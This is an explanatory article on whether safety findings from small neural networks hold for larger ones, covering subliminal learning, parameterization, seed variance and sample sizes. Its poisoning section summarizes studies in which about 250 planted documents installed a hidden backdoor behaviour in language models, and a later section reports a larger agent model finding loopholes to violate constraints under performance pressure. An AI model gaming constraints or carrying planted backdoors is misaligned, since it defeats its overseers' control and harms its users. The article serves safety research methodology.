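*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) expresses the argument through the tangent kernel. A teacher learns to classify handwritten digits, and a student then sees only images of random noise and learns to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, which were never trained. The student still learns to classify digits much better than chance. The extra outputs and the digit outputs use the same hidden layers, so there is a kernel between them, and the effect passes through it. The theory also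 predicts that more extra outputs carry more of the teacher's change to the student, and that random noise works better than structured images because it activates more of the network. The paper's experiments supported both predictions.

The guarantee covers only a first step near the shared weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that transfer stays reliable over many steps only if the derivative $J$ does not change too much. Moving the teacher further initially gives the student a clearer signal, but also takes the teacher away from the region where the argument holds. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) trains digit classifiers with 100 random seeds and presents evidence that gradient alignment persists beyond the first step and contributes to the transfer.

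In the lazy regime, $J$ is nearly constant by definition, so the one-step argument should hold for the whole run. This conclusion is an inference from the mathematics. Transfer could still occur under richer training, but the argument then neither guarantees it nor rules it out.

Results from language models fit the simple argument less well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Subliminal learning appeared reliably when the student trained adapters with Adam, but not with full fine-tuning or with plain SGD, even though SGD reached a similarly low training loss. The one-step proof applies most directly to plain gradient descent on all the weights, so it must leave out something that determines the size of the effect. The proof guarantees that the trait loss does not rise, but the change could still be too small to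 notice.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation for why the teacher and student need a shared initialization. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a bias into a slight shift in the data. Only a student with the same internal structure can recover the same bias from that shift. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect.

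The result of testing a dataset for a hidden trait can depend on the optimizer and adapter settings. A student trained with full fine-tuning may show no sign of the trait, while another copy of the same model, trained on the same data with adapters and Adam, acquires it.

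## Judging whether a small-model safety finding holds for larger models

Safety researchers train small models because they can't afford to experiment on large ones, so they have to argue that their findings would hold at a larger size. Theory can support part of that argument. If practical networks are finite approximations to an infinitely wide one, as Simon and colleagues suppose, then networks of different widths should behave alike once they are close enough to the limit. According to *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026), the approximation error under muP shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width, so a network 16 times wider should be about four times closer to the limit.

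### Evidence that small networks predict large ones

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) measured how wide a network has to be in practice to behave like an infinitely wide one. They trained muP networks of many widths and used the widest as a stand-in for the infinite limit.

| Task | Width at which networks nearly agree | Length of training |
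|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small photographs) | about 128 | one pass |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | about 512 | four passes |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | about 4,000 | one pass |

Besides reaching similar losses, sufficiently wide networks gave nearly the same scores to individual test inputs, and their hidden layers represented the same pairs of inputs as similar. In transformers, the attention patterns converged too.

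However, on ImageNet and text, narrow networks followed the wide ones early in training and then fell behind, the narrowest first. A feature that appears late is therefore harder to study in a narrow model than one that appears early. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removed the random differences between them but didn't match the performance of a single wide network, so an ensemble of small models can't replace a large one. When Vyas and colleagues repeated a set of 200,000 images many times, results on the training images no longer converged with width, although test results still did. They also did not find consistency across widths under the NTK parameterization.

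These comparisons used test inputs that resembled the training data. As in the coin task, agreement on such inputs is only indirect evidence that networks of different widths learn the same feature when two compete.

Safety experiments often change the training data and measure the effect on the model. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether such effects carry over from small models to larger ones. They trained language models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. Datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much compute. On some multiple-choice tests, this held even when the small model's accuracy was no better than guessing. A researcher may therefore learn something about larger models from the probability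 a small model gives to a bad answer, even if the small model never produces that answer.

The correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, for the smallest models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest. It also varied between individual examples. Khaddaj and colleagues measured loss, not behaviour. Their datasets also differed widely, whereas a safety experiment may change only a few hundred examples, and datasets that differ so little are harder to rank. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* reports that conclusions about which dataset is better can flip after minor changes to the small models' training settings.

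### Badly tuned small models

A small model can behave differently from a large one just because its settings are worse. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 to 268 million parameters with hundreds of randomly chosen settings. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million.

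These figures imply very different amounts of tuning. If a fraction $q$ of all settings are that good, the chance that at least one of $k$ random settings is that good is $1-(1-q)^k$. The table gives this chance.

| Settings tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 28% |
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99% |

Reaching 95 percent takes 37 settings for the small model and 10 for the large one. Someone who tries four settings at each size will often compare a badly tuned small model with a well-tuned large one, and may then conclude that size caused the difference in behaviour.

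Lourie and colleagues also tested how much tuning it takes to find a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters and the amount of data. With 4 settings per model size they could see no law, and with 64 they could see one but it predicted poorly. With 256 it was accurate. They conclude that small experiments are more useful than their reputation suggests if researchers tune thoroughly, and that doing so is practical. They calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

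Even well-tuned small models don't support extrapolation to much larger ones. When Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, the predicted winner at very large sizes depended on an assumption in the curve fit. One design was predicted to overtake the other if each had its own lowest possible loss, but not if both shared the same one. The researchers therefore trust the comparison only near the sizes they trained.

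They did not test muP, which might make small models less sensitive to their settings. They also limit their method to experiments that change the model and keep the data fixed, because models with equal loss have similar abilities only if they trained on the same data. Many safety experiments instead change the data and keep the model fixed.

### When the random seed decides

Well-tuned models of the same size can still learn different things. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained between 80 and 250 copies of each model, changing only the random seed. One task was to add numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that could do this and one that mostly failed.

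As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose fairly steadily, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model per size would probably see the jump and conclude that the ability appears suddenly at a certain size. Almost no copies succeeded with fewer than three layers or two attention heads per layer, so there was a minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most copies succeeded.

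Another of their tasks closely resembles the coin problem. Models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. In one setting, 90 percent of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule. Three-layer models scored around 70 percent on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, because they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero. Each larger model followed one rule more consistently, but a single run could have shown either rule.

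Ordinary training loss may not reveal such a split. When Zhao and colleagues continued training a pretrained model with 80 different seeds, the training losses formed one smooth cluster, while the losses on a multiple-choice exam formed several. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the same seed gives unrelated initial weights to models of different shapes.

A network's size can also directly change its odds of learning a feature. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), Edelman, Goel and colleagues trained two-layer networks on sparse parity, with 50 runs for each combination of width and dataset size. Wider networks learned the feature in a larger share of runs and needed fewer examples and steps.

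Their explanation is that each hidden unit is a separate lottery ticket. Suppose every unit starts with nonzero weights on a random tenth of the inputs, and the label depends on four inputs. The chance that a given unit has nonzero weights on all four is about $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. If one such unit is enough, a network of width 100 has about a 1 percent chance of containing it, a network of width 1,000 about 10 percent, and a network of width 10,000 about 63 percent.

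Extra lottery tickets help only while the network can learn features. Edelman and colleagues cite a proof that a fixed kernel cannot reach low squared error on this task from few examples, however wide the network is. Depending on the parameterization, widening a network can therefore make it more likely to learn a feature, by adding lottery tickets, or less likely, by making training lazy.

### How many runs are enough

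If a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of missing it in all of $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the runs fail to rule out at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}.$$

| Runs, none showing the behaviour | Rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A behaviour that appears in none of ten runs could still appear in a quarter of all models. Ruling out a rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence takes 59 runs, all without the behaviour.

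The bound applies only to the size tested. Suppose each hidden unit has the same independent chance of learning the feature, and a network learns it with probability $p$. A network 16 times wider then misses it with probability $(1-p)^{16}$. At $p=0.05$ this is 0.44, so after 59 clean runs at width 256, the behaviour could still appear in 56 percent of networks of width 4,096. Ruling out a rate of 5 percent at the larger width would take 935 runs at the smaller one. Few behaviours will follow this model exactly, but it shows how a substantial risk in large models can be very hard to detect in small ones.

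A single large run is weak evidence too. If a behaviour appears in 20 percent of small models, one large model has an 80 percent chance of not showing it even if size makes no difference.

### Two findings about poisoned data

Poisoned data are training examples that someone planted to make a model misbehave. Two large experiments seem to disagree about how model size affects this risk.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour from the same data. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for two of the three behaviours tested, and in the same direction but not significant for the third. In one family, Gemma-2, larger models were less affected.

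In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three seeds for each setting and proportionally more clean text for larger models. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to install a simple hidden behaviour, but 100 were not. The behaviour also appeared at a similar stage of training across sizes.

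Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same mixture of good and bad examples, so only the model changed. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the largest model also saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that two influences could roughly cancel, because larger models may learn more from each bad example while the extra clean text may slightly weaken the effect. Their results also don't rule out a moderate effect of size. The number of bad documents needed lies somewhere between 100 and 250, so it could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5.

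Whether the small-model result transferred depends on whether poisoning is measured as a number of documents or as a percentage of the training data. The number needed was almost the same for the smallest and largest models. Someone who took the smallest model's percentage as the requirement would have predicted that the largest needed about 5,400 documents.

Neither experiment separates size from richness. Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate and default adapter rank for every model. A shared learning rate can move the activations of wider models further, so some of the extra susceptibility may have come from the training recipe. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

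### A test with two parameterizations

A researcher can separate the effect of width from the effect of richness by training the same series of model sizes under two parameterizations that agree at the smallest width.

This example uses the network with one hidden layer, trained by plain gradient descent, with an output scale of 0.1 at width 256. One version of the ladder follows muP, and the other follows the NTK parameterization with a constant learning rate. The earlier estimate gives the following movement of the hidden weights.

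| Width | Movement under muP | Movement under NTK |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 31% |
| 4,096 | 63% | 16% |

The two versions are the same run at width 256 and differ only in richness at width 4,096. As in a richness sweep, the researcher should compare the networks at the same training loss and repeat the comparison at several loss values.

If a behaviour changes with width under the NTK rule but stays constant under muP, the change comes from the training regime rather than size. If it changes in the same way under both, size is the likely cause. A change under muP but not under NTK is harder to interpret, because under NTK the effect of lazier training may be cancelling a real effect of width.

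An extra control that makes the small network lazier without changing its size settles most doubtful cases. At width 256, raising the output scale from 0.1 to 0.4, with the learning rate corrected for the new scale, lowers the movement to 16 percent. If this network behaves like the NTK network of width 4,096, the change in richness alone is enough to produce the result.

The design needs enough seeds to compare rates. Suppose the behaviour appears in 12 of 20 muP networks and 4 of 20 NTK networks at the largest width. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. With the same rates but only five seeds each (3 of 5 against 1 of 5), it would arise by chance 52 percent of the time. Using 20 seeds for each of the six settings, including the control, requires 120 runs.

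Several mistakes would spoil the comparison:

- Retuning the NTK learning rate upwards at each width can restore feature learning and remove the contrast. With Adam, the lazy version needs a hidden-layer rate that falls as $1/n$.
- Starting with a network that is already lazy at width 256 makes both ladders lazy from end to end.
- Without a measurement of the change in the activations at every width, the regime is only an assumption.
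- Poor scaling in the muP ladder can look like an effect of size. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) offers a check for models trained with the best balance of size and data. After rescaling so that compute and loss both end at one, the loss curves of different sizes fall on a single curve, unless the settings were scaled badly.

Researchers have already used this approach outside safety. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) studied networks that learn tasks in sequence and tend to forget earlier ones. Widening a network helped only when it also made training lazier, so the benefit came from the lazier training rather than from size itself. For the same purpose, *Spectral Reach* (2026) repeated a series of image transformers under muP, with widths from 96 to 384.

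The test covers only width. In the addition task of Zhao and colleagues, one-layer models of every width tried were perfect on numbers of the length they had trained on but failed on longer ones. Testing one-layer models at increasing widths would have wrongly suggested that larger models can't learn to add longer numbers. The width test is still worth running, as their counting task shows. Average accuracy fell over some range of widths, which they attribute to a change in the share of successful runs. But they used the same learning rate for all widths from 64 to 1,024, so the training recipe may have contributed to the fall.

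### How much this matters for safety work

Most safety researchers never choose a parameterization. They download a model or fine-tune one through a company's interface, and the models they compare differ in training data, post-training and ability. A critic can reasonably argue that these differences explain most cases where a finding fails to transfer, and that richness matters little.

A good deal of evidence supports this. *aiXamine* (2026) found that models with the same architecture but different post-training often differed more in safety than models from unrelated developers did. Within families, safety improved with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off, which suggests that smaller models may lack the capacity for some safety behaviours. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and reports that post-training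 and distillation (training on another model's outputs) can make safety worse. The choice of training data also explained most of the apparent disagreement about emergent misalignment in small models.

Greater ability can also make a model either more or less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put models under pressure to meet performance targets. OpenAI's gpt-oss with 120 billion parameters behaved unsafely in 12.5 percent of the cases where the 20-billion version was safe. The larger model investigated its environment more thoroughly and found loopholes that the smaller one missed. In the Qwen family, the larger model was safe in 16.2 percent of cases where the smaller one failed, and the reverse happened in only 1.2 percent. This was because the larger Qwen model more often recognized the ethical problem and refused.

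Even within one model family, one safety problem can shrink with scale while another grows. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites results for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text. Between 7 and 72 billion parameters, its reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5 to 4.7 percent, while its tendency to agree with users about images despite contrary evidence rose from 72.4 to 95.3 percent. A change in richness is not the obvious explanation for either trend.

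The critic's case is strongest for comparisons between released models. It is weaker as a general claim, because none of these comparisons measured or varied richness, so they can't show that richness matters little. The learning rate, length and adapter settings of post-training also affect how far the features move, so post-training and the regime can both explain the same result.

Claims about capability thresholds need the same care. The larger gpt-oss model did do something the smaller one failed to do. But when the evidence for a threshold is one run per size, the work of Zhao and colleagues gives good reason to suspect that the odds of success change gradually with model size.

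The objection mostly fails for researchers who train their own models, because even using a library's defaults means choosing a parameterization. Those who depend on released models can sometimes pick a model family whose training recipe is documented. For example, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) released the *Cerebras-GPT* models, which have 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and described how muP made the best settings more predictable at large sizes.

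A broader reply is that safety work needs a theory of training. Simon and colleagues argue that governments will probably have to regulate powerful AI systems, and that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. A theory that identified the variables that matter would help with oversight and give interpretability research a firmer base. The argument is strong for extrapolation, because without some theory, a trend across five model sizes gives no reason to expect the same trend at the sixth.

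This is a reason to study training, but it does not establish that parameterization causes many transfer failures. Simon and colleagues also expect their kind of theory to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, and a large share of safety experiments are small and handcrafted.

A theory can also be correct in a limit that real networks never approach. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes this complaint about singular learning theory, the source of the local learning coefficient. The theory's predictions become exact as the amount of data goes to infinity for a fixed network, but the post argues that guaranteeing them for a realistic network could take data exponential in the number of parameters. Its author still values the measurements the theory inspired. The infinite-width theory of feature learning is better supported at realistic scale, since Vyas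 and colleagues checked its limit against networks of practical width, though only for the quantities they measured.

How much attention richness deserves therefore depends on the experiment. When a result differs between two released models, researchers should first examine data, post-training and ability. When it differs across a series of model sizes that the researchers trained themselves, richness should be near the top of the list, because they can test it with a few runs that take little compute.

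### Questions for a small-model safety paper

1. What changed along with size? Depth, the amount of data, post-training and distillation can each produce a trend that looks like an effect of parameter count.
2. Which optimizer, learning rates and initial weights did each size use, and did the authors tune every size? The smallest models need the widest search.
3. How far did the activations move at each size? A paper that reports only the loss leaves open whether its large models were lazier than its small ones.
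4. How many seeds did the authors run at each size, and do they show every run? An average of 50 percent could mean that all models misbehave half the time or that half of them always do.
5. If the behaviour never appeared, what rate do the runs rule out? "We did not observe it" in three runs is compatible with a rate of 63 percent.
6. When did training stop? The behaviour may have been about to appear, or to disappear.
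7. Do the test inputs separate the intended feature from the likeliest wrong one? If both give the same answer on every input, agreement between sizes proves little.
8. Could the smallest model do the task at all? A model that can't find a loophole will look safer than one that can.
9. Which quantity do the authors extrapolate? A count, a percentage and a probability can lead to very different predictions for a large model.
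10. What result at the next size up would show that the claim is wrong, and has anyone run that experiment?
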